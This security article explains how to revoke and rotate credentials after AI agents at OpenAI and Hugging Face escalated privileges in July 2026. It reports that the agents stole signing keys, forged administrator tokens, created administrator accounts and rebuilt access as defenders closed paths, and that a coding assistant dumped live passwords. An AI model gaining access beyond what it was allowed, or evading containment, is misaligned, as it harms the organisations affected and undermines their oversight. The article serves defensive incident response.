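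Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent running the internal research model read a credential for a connector in the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, several clusters shared the credential, which had administrator rights. The agent used it to list about 54 destinations.

| Action | Node credential | Connector credential |
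|---|---|---|
| Read one node and its pod | yes | yes |
| List what else is in the cluster | refused | yes |
| Read the cluster's stored secrets | refused | yes |
| Create pods | not reported | yes |
| Act in other clusters | not reported | yes |

The "yes" entries for the connector reflect its administrator rights, not necessarily what the agent did with it. OpenAI describes the agent's initial use of the connector as a "read-only inventory", so at first the used permissions (U) were far narrower than the granted ones (G). According to trackr.live, Hugging Face says that the agent held administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI instead reports that the agent gained equivalent access to one cluster and created a highly privileged pod in another.

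Hugging Face has accepted that the connector's permissions were a mistake. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the security vendor Delinea, quotes the company as saying "we had wrongly provisioned that broker". The node credential looks like a good example of least privilege by comparison, and it was one for the agent whose requests were refused.

However, the table covers only what each credential permits directly. Trackr.live reports that during the main intrusion a node's identity could also request tokens for other services. One of those services managed storage, and its role could create pods anywhere in the cluster. If a credential lets its holder obtain another credential, the second one's permissions belong in G as well:

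G = P(c₀) ∪ P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ …

Here c₀ is the credential the agent starts with, and each later credential is one it can obtain with those it already has. A node credential can therefore have a small P(c₀) and still lead to a large G. If a server refuses to list a cluster's secrets, the credential used lacks that permission, but the agent may be able to get another that the server will accept.

### Would a narrower connector have prevented the harm?

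We can apply the causation test to the connector by supposing that Hugging Face had issued a separate connector credential for each cluster, without administrator rights. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what access the connector needed, but it probably didn't need full control of several clusters through one secret.

| Harm | Still possible with a narrower connector? |
|---|---|
| Running commands on dataset workers and taking full control of a production node | Yes, this apparently happened before the agents used the connector |
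| Taking the keys to the private network and the code repositories | Yes, the agents had both by 20:18 UTC on 11 July |
| Downloading four private code repositories | Probably, because the agents used keys like these to do it |
| Gaining administrator rights in further clusters | Probably not |
| Downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the agents needed the connector to get the private file. They downloaded the file with a token they had made using secret material stolen from Hugging Face's production systems. Trackr.live's account places that theft after the connector in the sequence of events, but doesn't establish whether the theft depended on it.

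The connector's excess permissions probably caused the spread to other clusters, but not the break-in or most of the known theft of credentials and code. Trackr.live argues that the storage service's role was the most damaging mistake. The order of events supports this, because the agents had used that role to take control of a node before they gained anything through the connector. If Hugging Face had corrected only the connector's permissions, an intruder could still have done serious damage within the first cluster.

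The test can't show how likely a harm was without the excess, but that matters less here than usual because about 700 agents took part in the attack and shared what they found. If each had a 1% chance of finding another way into a second cluster, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%. The true figure would be lower because agents running the same model tend to try the same things. Even so, an owner facing hundreds of cooperating agents should assume they will probably find any possible route.

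## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: what was revoked and replaced

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI revoked the credentials that its agents had used to take over Artifactory, its internal package service. Two weeks later, agents were administrators of the rebuilt service again, because they had found a copy of a key that could produce new credentials.

### Expiry, revocation and rotation

*Revocation* ends a credential before the *expiry* time its issuer set. *Rotation* means issuing a new credential and disabling the old one. Teams can easily miss the second step because their programs run normally with the new key, even while the old key still gives access to the account.

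Changing a password can leave the same gap. Suppose Ravi, the engineer with the repair agent, signs in at 09:50, and the agent receives a one-hour token for the billing service. At 10:00 his employer learns that someone has stolen his password and resets it. The old password no longer works, but the agent's token may keep working until 10:50 because the billing service checks only the token.

Some services check every token with the issuer, so a revocation takes effect immediately. This adds a request each time, and the service can't check tokens while the issuer is down. Many services instead accept *self-contained tokens*, which hold the user's name, the scope and the expiry time. The issuer signs each token with a private signing key, and each service checks the signature with its own copy of the matching public key. Because the service doesn't contact the issuer, it can't detect that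 a token has been revoked.

The issuer can still stop such a token before it expires by withdrawing the public key. As trackr.live points out, this takes effect at different times in different services, because each service trusts the old key until it refreshes its copy. The token therefore works at a given service until it expires or that service drops the old key, whichever comes first.

Suppose a company revokes a key at 12:00. The billing service refreshes its copy every hour, most recently at 11:45, and the archive refreshes its copy once a day, most recently at 11:30.

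| Service | Drops the old key | Stolen token that expires at 13:00 works until | Forged token with a one-week life works until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 12:45 | 12:45 | 12:45 |
| Archive | 11:30 the next day | 13:00 | 11:30 the next day |

The last column applies to a thief who has the signing key and can write any expiry time into a token. Only D(v) limits that thief, unless the service refuses tokens with long lifetimes. A company therefore has to know how often each service refreshes its keys, and according to trackr.live, most have probably never written this down.

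### Ending an AWS session early

Temporary cloud sessions can also outlast the credential that opened them. If a program uses a long-term access key to open a 12-hour session under an AWS role at 09:00, and the owner deletes the key at 09:30, the session can continue until 21:00. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them. But AWS checks their permissions at every request, so the owner can still remove those permissions.

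AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes the method, which is to add a policy to the role that denies everything to sessions issued before a set time. Suppose the furniture shop's staff had noticed the missing table at 14:45, when the support agent's session still had about 15 minutes left. They could have added this to the agent's role:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
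  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-11-10T14:45:00Z" }
  }
}
```

AWS issued the agent's credentials at 14:29:40, so it would have refused all requests made with them from then on. A session opened at 14:46 would have worked. A button in AWS's console writes the same policy, with the cutoff time set about 30 seconds in the future to allow for the delay before a new policy applies everywhere.

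The policy has several limits:

- It stops every older session of the role, including those of agents working on other tickets. AWS warns that users can lose unsaved work.
- It doesn't affect long-term keys, because requests signed with them contain no issue time.
- If the agent has already used its role to take on a second one, the second role needs its own policy.
- Anyone who can still take on the role can open a new session, which the policy allows.

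A narrower denial causes less disruption. AWS's security blog recommends blocking a particular user's sessions by their ID or source identity instead of shutting down or deleting the whole role. The shop could have blocked only the session for ticket 4417. That works if the investigator knows which sessions are bad. When the investigator suspects outside users or another company's account, AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* suggests denying all of the role's sessions.

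Some of this has to be set up beforehand. For employees who sign in through AWS's central login service, AWS's *Revoke user access* assumes the company already has a deny-all policy in place, and recommends automating the steps.

### What OpenAI revoked, by date

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents controlled the package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the early hours of 6 July they had a rebuilt service running. They removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the requests that agents had used to obtain an administrator's token with it. If OpenAI had only revoked the administrator tokens, any agent with the shared credential could have obtained another.

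The company restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Two days later, the rebuilt service issued agents the year-long tokens that belonged to no named user. The agents tried again to gain administrator rights and at first failed, so the repairs had helped somewhat. But four days after the revocation, agents already held working credentials that weren't on OpenAI's list.

On 13 July, agents exploited another flaw in the rebuilt service, took its signing key and made themselves an administrator token. Revoking every credential on 5 July wouldn't have prevented this new theft. Agents also had extensive control of the old service between 26 June and 4 July and might have been able to read a signing key then, but OpenAI reports no key theft from that period.

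On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that was readable without a login. They used it to make a new administrator token, which the service accepted. OpenAI notes that agents that can create new administrator credentials don't need to keep a hidden program running in the system. The same day, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud secret store. These included master keys for the package service and credentials for the security monitoring tool, which could help an intruder interfere with what defenders see.

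In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI gives exact times for one account, which an agent created at 16:48 UTC on 19 July and responders deleted about eight hours later. Responders still needed to replace the signing key, because anyone with the key could make a new administrator token and create another account. Replacing only the key would have left the 22 accounts in place, with whatever passwords or tokens agents had given them.

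OpenAI then began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage, and later removed the package service from that research environment. The removal should have made the year-long tokens there and every copy of the signing key useless, including copies that nobody had found, because nothing would accept them any more.

OpenAI does not say how many of the 956 secrets it replaced. According to Willison's timeline, which is based on OpenAI's talk, the company began revoking affected credentials on 19 July.

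### A signing key and its copies

A stolen token has a fixed scope and usually expires. With a stolen signing key, a thief can make tokens for any user, with any scope, for as long as services trust the key. According to Trackr.live, the issuer has no record of these tokens because it never issued them. But if services record the ID of each token they accept, an investigator can look for forged tokens by checking for IDs that the issuer never assigned.

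Once every service rejects the old key, it no longer matters how many copies exist or who has them. Deleting leftover copies makes sense too, but nobody can prove they have found them all, and in OpenAI's case agents had also sent a signing key to an external site.

If OpenAI had replaced the key between 13 and 19 July, the leftover material would have been useless. It didn't yet know about the theft, but a company can replace keys on a schedule without evidence of one. About six days passed between the theft and the reuse. If OpenAI had replaced the key every seven days, starting on a random day, the chance of replacing it in that gap would have been 6/7, or about 86%. With a 30-day schedule, it would have been 6/30, or 20%. A schedule wouldn't have stopped agents from using the original flaw again to take the new key, so it protects best against someone who has only a copy of the old key.

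A company can also keep the key in a separate system that signs tokens without revealing the key, so an intruder can't copy it. An intruder who takes over the program that requests signatures can still get any token signed until someone cuts off that program's access. To limit this, trackr.live recommends a check that refuses to sign tokens with unusual users, scopes or lifetimes.

### Hugging Face's wider rotation

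By the time Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over, and begun rotating its secrets more widely as a precaution. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Trackr.live reports that Hugging Face also replaced its own signing key, which agents had stolen and used to make identity tokens.

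The evidence supports the wider rotation. The agents had scrambled much of the data they sent out. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a digest by the IT firm noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets. Hugging Face found the rest by reproducing the agents' scrambling method. Replacing only the secrets found in the first search would have left the other 75% working.

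Even the better list may have had gaps. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face writes that it could decipher "most" of the agents' scrambled payloads. Secrets also tend to be stored together. According to trackr.live, one object that the agents read in Hugging Face's production systems held 136 keys, so missing a single event could have meant missing more than a hundred credentials. Rotating every credential the agents could read is safer than rotating only those the logs show they took.

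The agents had obtained some credentials from a cloud service that gives each machine its own identity. After the incident, noze reports, Hugging Face blocked the programs in its cluster from reaching that service. Replacing the credentials alone would not have been enough, because an intruder who got back into one of those programs could have requested the new ones.

On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials in its agents' files, which provided an unplanned test of the rotation. Willison's timeline suggests that none of the credentials still worked by then, but OpenAI's written report confirms this for only two. The others may still have worked that day.

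### What to replace, in order

The two companies' experience suggests the following list, ordered from what the agent certainly had to what it or others may have.

| What to revoke or replace | Reason | How to check that the old one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The credential the agent used | The agent had it, and its logs may contain a copy | Repeat a harmless request that it could make before |
| 2. Sessions and tokens issued through it | They can outlast it | Try an old session and an old refresh token |
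| 3. Signing keys the agent could reach | Their holder can make new tokens | Send a harmless test token signed with the old key to every service that trusted it |
| 4. Accounts, keys and devices the agent created | They keep working without the original credential | Compare the current list with one from before the incident, then try to sign in with a removed account |
| 5. Credentials readable from where the agent ran | Reading them may leave no record | Try each old value, and confirm that its replacement dates from after the agent lost access |
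| 6. Copies held by others | The owner can't delete them | Try the old value from outside the company's network, as another holder would |
| 7. Exposed tokens of third parties | The next person to find them can use them too | Ask the token's owner or issuer to confirm that it is dead |

If the agent may have taken a signing key, that key is the first credential to revoke, because anyone who holds it can create new credentials as fast as the owner revokes the others.

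At Hugging Face, agents used a stolen key to enrol an outside machine in the company's private network. Replacing the key stops anyone from using the old one to enrol more machines, but it may not disconnect a machine that has already joined. The network's owner has to remove that machine separately, which is easy to forget.

"Copies held by others" includes copies that agents have passed to one another or stored in an outsider's account, as OpenAI's agents did. Transcripts of an agent's work can also contain copies. The owner can ask whoever has a copy to delete it, but should make sure the old value no longer works rather than rely on the deletion.

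To check that a credential has been revoked, a responder should try a request that the credential used to allow, preferably one that only reads. Hugging Face's servers refused to give the agent a cluster's secrets even while the node credential it was using was still valid, so a refusal of the same request after revocation would not show that the revocation had worked.

The responder shouldn't test tokens that belong to strangers. Trying the 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, as an agent did, would mean entering other people's accounts without permission. The responder should instead tell the issuer, which can revoke the tokens itself. OpenAI wrote that it was notifying the owners of services where its models had used exposed credentials.

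Telling people to replace their own tokens is slower and less reliable than revoking the tokens for them. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, retested valid secrets it had first found in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026. Hugging Face's general advice to users was sensible, but many probably ignored it. An issuer that knows a token is public has a good case for revoking it first and explaining afterwards.

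### Does rotating everything do more harm than good?

Engineers reasonably fear replacing hundreds of secrets at once, because old programs often depend on keys without anyone having documented it. If one in 50 of OpenAI's 956 secrets had an undocumented program depending on it, replacing them all would have broken about 19 programs, which responders would have had to repair while still dealing with the agents.

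Planned rotations avoid this with an overlap. The owner issues the new credential, moves each program to it, and disables the old one once it no longer seems to be in use. For a signing key, services accept both the old and the new key for a while. After a theft, though, the intruder can use the old credential for the whole overlap.

Revoking a credential at once is better if p × H > C, where p is the probability that an intruder has it, H is the harm the intruder could do during an orderly replacement, and C is the cost of the outage that immediate revocation would cause. Suppose an outage costs $5,000. A database administrator's key with a 5% chance of having been stolen and $400,000 of possible harm has an expected harm of $20,000, so the owner should revoke it immediately. A key that only downloads public packages, with a 50% chance of having been stolen and $1,000 of possible harm, has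 an expected harm of $500, so the owner can replace it over the following days.

These numbers will be guesses, but they show why the order can't depend only on the likelihood of theft. The calculation also treats credentials as independent, which they often aren't. If the package key can help its holder obtain the administrator's key, as OpenAI's shared credential did, H has to include the harm from both.

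Replacing credentials one by one is especially risky against an agent that works quickly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agent as having "rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path". Suppose an intruder has credential A, which can read the store that holds credential B. If the owner replaces B first, the intruder can read the new B from the store, and the owner has gone through an outage for nothing. Revoking A first keeps the new B safe, unless the old B can also read the store. In that case, the owner must revoke both before putting a new secret there.

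The other objection is that revocation and rebuilding can destroy evidence. Wiping a machine removes the files and running programs that would show what an agent did, and deleting an account may remove the record of who created it. Once a token is revoked, its issuer may no longer report its scope.

Both companies benefited from preserving records. If somebody had wiped the Modal customer's sandbox to stop the attack, Hugging Face would have lost the logs it used to rebuild its timeline. OpenAI's responders arranged to preserve the files in the outsider's account and remove them from public view. If they had deleted everything in the account, the two companies might not have made the connection on 20 July.

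Preserved evidence can contain working credentials, so a copy of a compromised disk needs at least as much protection as the original, and agents shouldn't be able to read it.

### The order of work

Responders can limit both outages and lost evidence by working in this order:

1. **Preserve records.** They copy whatever revocation, rebuilding or automatic deletion would remove, such as the list of live sessions, each token's scope and issue date, the accounts and their creation times, the current policies, and the disks of affected machines. Logs that the provider deletes after a day or two come first. If the agent is still doing damage, responders can't wait for a full copy, but they can disable an account without deleting it or disconnect a machine without wiping it.
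2. **Contain the agent.** They stop its runs, cut its network access and close the flaw it used. Responders also have to check that the block works. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came after its security team had cut network access, according to noze.
3. **Revoke by reach.** They begin with credentials that can issue, read or create others, such as signing keys, administrator accounts and access to secret stores, and end the sessions opened through them. Credentials that lead to one another have to go together. A read-only key that leads nowhere else can wait for an orderly replacement.
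4. **Replace with a narrower scope.** An exact copy of the old permissions would let the next agent do the same damage. For Hugging Face's connector, a suitable replacement would be the separate, limited credential for each cluster. New secrets should go somewhere that agents can't read.
5. **Verify.** They run the checks in the table, confirm that the company's own programs work with the new credentials, and keep watching for attempts to use the old ones. A refused attempt may come from a forgotten program that still needs updating. If no such program explains it, somebody still has a copy, and the address behind the request is a new lead.

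## Secrets an agent has read: a coding assistant's leak and the Salesloft Drift theft

The agents at PocketOS and Hugging Face used the credentials they found. An agent can also expose a credential just by reading it, because the software around the agent copies whatever the agent reads to several other places.

### The assistant that couldn't find its settings

On 22 November 2026, TechRadar published *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), which describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. The exposed secrets included production passwords and HR tokens. The assistant admitted the leak. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

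TechRadar tagged the article with the names of NordLayer, a security company, and its product AI Scout, so the story probably came from NordLayer. Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026), published a month earlier, presents AI Scout as a way for companies to see their staff's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place. NordLayer therefore gains from alarming stories about agents. This one may well be accurate, but the affected company does not appear to have published a technical report.

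"Leaked" could mean that the passwords appeared on the developer's own screen or that a stranger obtained them. An owner would need to know which, and whether anyone has replaced the passwords since. The assistant's admission is weak evidence on both points, for the same reasons that the PocketOS agent's "confession" is.

This behaviour is plausible. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists secrets exposed in plain text among four failures that the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, kept finding over six months of testing agents. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, tested agents for data leaks in 12 realistic tasks without an attacker, because most earlier research had looked at deliberate theft.

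An *environment variable* is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Developers often store passwords in these variables to keep them out of code. By default, a program inherits the variables of the program that started it, so an assistant started from a developer's terminal usually has every secret loaded in that terminal. An ordinary program looks up only the value it needs, but an agent looking for a missing setting may run `env`, which prints every variable, including the secrets.

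The assistant didn't need to see any of the values. It could have listed only the variables' names to check whether a setting existed. To connect to a database, it could have written `$DB_PASSWORD` in the command, and the computer would have filled in the password when the command ran. The model would then have seen only the name, unless the command printed the password.

Reading all the values was overreach, since the code review didn't require it. But the values were already on the computer, so no server could refuse the request or record it in an audit log. The best record of which secrets an agent has read this way is its session transcript, which also contains the secrets themselves.

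### Where the copies go

Suppose Ravi's coding assistant prints his environment variables, including a database password, and then makes another 60 requests to the model. The password is in the model's *context*, the text the model works from. The model retains nothing between requests, so the assistant's software resends the conversation each time. Unless the software shortens the conversation, the password goes to the model's provider 60 times.

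Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe how a secret spreads from there. (The "tokens" in the title are the pieces of text that a model processes, not access tokens.) They divide the process into five stages:

1. **Introduction.** A message, file or tool setting contains a reusable secret.
2. **Propagation.** The agent's software copies it into the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
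3. **Trigger.** An attacker's planted instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. **Execution.** Somebody, or the agent, uses the secret to read, change or delete something.
5. **Persistence.** The secret keeps working outside the session in which the agent read it.

The coding assistant's leak covers at least the first three stages, with an ordinary mistake as the trigger.

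When a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in files of this type in public code repositories. It found another 1,160 in the repositories' histories, in shared settings files and in saved chat transcripts. On the security site ironPeak, a security professional describes accidentally committing such a file, which contained database passwords and API keys.

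Developers also write secrets into the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Radware's *The New .env* reports that in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through one of these files, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. A team that checked only its setup guides would have missed it. The leaked credentials included connection details and passwords for production databases.

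If an agent saves a secret in its memory, the notes it keeps for later sessions, the secret can reappear after the user has deleted the original conversation. The agent may also copy the secret into a ticket, a commit or a message to a colleague, often while trying to help with an error.

| Copy | Can the owner delete it? |
|---|---|
| The model's context | Yes, by ending the session, but reopening a saved transcript restores it |
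| Transcripts and settings on the developer's computer | Yes, if the owner also deals with backups |
| The agent's memory | Usually, if the owner can find the note |
| A ticket or message | The original, but perhaps not the email notifications it produced |
| A commit | From the owner's repository, by rewriting its history, but not from other people's copies |
| The model provider's logs | Only by asking the provider, whose deletion the owner can't check |

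Only rotating the credential makes the last three harmless, and it also deals with the first three. People often make the mistake of deleting a commit without changing the password, because the file looks clean afterwards.

### Two million planted secrets

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos tested whether anyone reads the passwords that people send to model providers. Its researchers planted *canary tokens*, fake secrets that alert their owner when somebody uses them, in two million prompts (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The tokens were web links unique to each prompt and AWS keys that worked but led to empty accounts.

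Attackers had broken into three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the attackers in the largest breach stole every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Within hours, the attackers tried some of the keys. They also searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add their own users.

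Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, meaning the provider shouldn't store prompts and responses after processing them. The setting doesn't help against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive, but it is still worth using because data that isn't stored can't be leaked later.

Other copies were made without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace in which resellers compete to pass requests on to a model, and any reseller who switches on logging can read the requests. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, admitted that its security monitoring had extracted links from requests, including some marked for zero retention, and had automatically opened some of the links. It deleted the links from its logs, but if one of the opened links had been a private download address, the monitoring software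 would already have used it.

Many of these requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to a range of model hosts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It also lists the providers' own announcements, including one from Together about prompts leaked in June and July. If customers first heard of that leak in November, anyone who had sent a password in June had gone about five months without a reason to change it.

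Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed, search their prompts and outputs for keys, and revoke any they found. Searching the outputs matters because an agent may have read a secret from a file and repeated it, without anyone having typed it.

In the Dragos test, thieves stole a couple of hundred keys from nearly two million prompts, or roughly one key per 10,000 prompts. The true rate was higher, because that figure counts only the largest breach and the test would have missed any thief who never tried the canaries. The rate was also far higher at the hosts that attackers had entered. But for a company that uses one reputable provider, the test suggests that most secrets sent in prompts are not stolen, which matters for deciding how urgently to replace them.

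### A separate component that adds the key

Kenney and colleagues propose keeping the secret out of the model's context from the start. In their design, the owner stores the key in a *vault* and links it to a particular service. The agent receives only the name of the connection. To list a user's GitHub repositories, for example, it would work like this:

1. The agent writes a request to GitHub without a key and names the GitHub connection.
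2. A component outside the agent's reach checks that the request is going to the address set for that connection.
3. The component adds the key and sends the request.
4. GitHub's answer goes back to the agent.

The key never enters the context, so it can't be copied from there into a transcript or a provider's logs. This removes the first two stages of the chain.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial version of this design. All of them work for Corvic. They ran code in the product's sandbox with one connection at a time, first to FRED, an economic data service, and then to GitHub, and made 16 checks whose expected results they had written down beforehand. All 16 came out as expected:

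- The GitHub request succeeded although the code making it held no key.
- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables appeared to contain a secret, and none of 12 common locations for stored credentials existed.
- Three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no key.
- OpenAI's servers rejected a request for lack of a key, so the vault had not sent them GitHub's.
- The addresses where cloud machines usually collect their own credentials did not respond.

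The FRED connection was safe but didn't work. The vault had been set to put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues count this separately as a configuration failure. It also slightly weakens the FRED half of the experiment, because nothing in that run shows that the vault attached a key to any request, and a vault that attached none would also have passed the leak tests. The GitHub run is better evidence because the vault authenticated the request and the code still couldn't find the key.

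Sixteen checks on one product show that the design can work, but they are weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, in which one server sends a request on to another, or a connected service that an attacker controls. Such a service would receive the key in normal use and could include it in its reply.

A vault also puts many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's disclosure in June 2024 that someone had accessed secrets its users had stored for their applications. This risk is a reason to limit each key's scope even when no agent can see the key.

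### What an agent can do with a key it never sees

An agent that can't read a key can still misuse the connection that uses it. If the GitHub key allows deletion, the vault will add the key to a request to delete a repository, just as it would for a request to read one. At PocketOS, a vault would have kept the token out of the file where the agent found it, but an agent connected to Railway with the same account's permissions could still have sent the same deletion request.

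Kenney and colleagues make the point with scores. They rated eight threats for likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5, and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A thief keeps using a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| An attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| The connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

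These are the researchers' own judgments about their employer's product, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the order is sensible. The vault helps most with pasted secrets and least with excess permissions, which an owner has to reduce at the service that issued the key. Kenney and colleagues also recommend a person's approval and a fixed check outside the model for deletions, payments and bulk exports.

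The vault also protects only the keys stored in it. Suppose the furniture shop's support agent connects to a helpdesk through a vault, and a customer has pasted a password into a ticket. The agent never sees the helpdesk's key, but when it reads the ticket, the customer's password enters its context.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat product, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce, including support records that contained keys. The attackers were people. No AI agent caused the theft, and Drift's chatbot didn't misbehave.

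Salesloft later said that the attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there. Keeping the tokens out of a language model's context would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers took them from the company that stored them.

Google's threat intelligence group said in an advisory on 26 August that the thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 and 18 August. It judged that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. They exported large amounts of data, then searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. They also deleted the export jobs they had created, but Salesforce's logs remained intact, so customers could still check what the attackers had requested.

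On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. This ended the access those tokens gave but did not revoke the keys in the stolen records. For example, an AWS key that a customer had pasted into a support ticket two years earlier would still have worked on 21 August. Google then found that the theft went beyond the Salesforce connection, and on 28 August it widened its advice, telling Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

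Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, was one of the companies affected. In its account of 2 September, it wrote that between 12 and 17 August the attackers had taken the text of customers' support cases. Cloudflare searched the same text for secrets and found 104 of its own API tokens. It had seen no suspicious activity involving them, but replaced them all. It warned customers to treat anything they had shared through its support system, including logs, tokens and passwords, as compromised.

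Cloudflare could replace the 104 tokens because it had issued them, but if a customer had pasted in a password for another company's service, Cloudflare could only tell the customer. Somebody had to trace each secret back to its issuer, which is slow when a record contains only a string of characters and the words "try this one".

It made sense to replace even tokens that nobody had misused, because the attackers had already copied the text and were known to be searching for keys. The lack of suspicious activity showed only that they hadn't used these tokens yet. A support agent that reads the same records creates a weaker version of the problem, because it copies the customers' keys to its transcripts and its model's provider, though usually no thief receives them.

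### How long a leaked secret keeps working

The vendor GitGuardian found that 64% of valid secrets from 2022 still worked in January 2026. Kenney and colleagues point out that such figures depend on what a vendor's detectors recognise, but they also cite academic research that found many secrets in public repositories still valid long after their owners had committed them.

If the secrets in GitGuardian's sample were on average three and a half years old and stopped working at a steady rate, about 12% failed each year, and half would still work after 5.4 years. The steady rate is a simplification, since owners who notice a leak probably act in the first few days and the rest may never act. The thieves in Dragos's test took only hours to try a stolen key, so an owner who puts off replacing a leaked password is relying on nobody having taken it.

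### When reading alone justifies rotation

An owner can decide whether to rotate a secret by asking who can now see a copy, how long the secret will work, and what it allows. Rotation is justified if a copy has reached anyone who was not already entitled to use the secret, unless it will expire before that person could plausibly try it. What the secret allows determines how fast the owner has to act.

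| Secret the agent read | Lifetime | Who can see a copy | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production database password | No expiry | Only the developer, because the model runs on the same computer | Delete the copies and keep the password |
| Production database password | No expiry | The model provider, and colleagues who can open transcripts | Replace it within days, or revoke it at once if the provider reports a breach |
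| Production database password | No expiry | Anyone, through a public commit | Revoke it at once |
| Token for reading one calendar | One hour | The model provider | Let it expire, if the agent read no refresh token |
| Password for a test database with invented data | No expiry | The model provider | Replace it at the next planned rotation |
| Signing key | No expiry | The model provider | Replace it the same day |

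The second row is the most common case and the most open to dispute. Suppose theft of the database password would cost $400,000, and each request containing the password has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to theft. Sending it once has an expected cost of $40, and sending it in 100 requests has an expected cost of at most $4,000. An orderly replacement that takes $200 of an engineer's time is clearly worth it after 100 requests but arguably not after one. An emergency shutdown of the database would be hard to justify in either case. Because the one-in-10,000 figure is rough, an owner with a long-lived, powerful key should lean towards replacing the key.

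By this rule, the owner of the passwords in the TechRadar case should have replaced them even without evidence that a stranger had seen them, unless the model ran locally and nobody else could open its transcripts. The passwords were live and gave access to production systems and staff data.

But the assistant could have exposed the new passwords in the next session too, unless the owner first moved the secrets out of the files and environment variables it could read.
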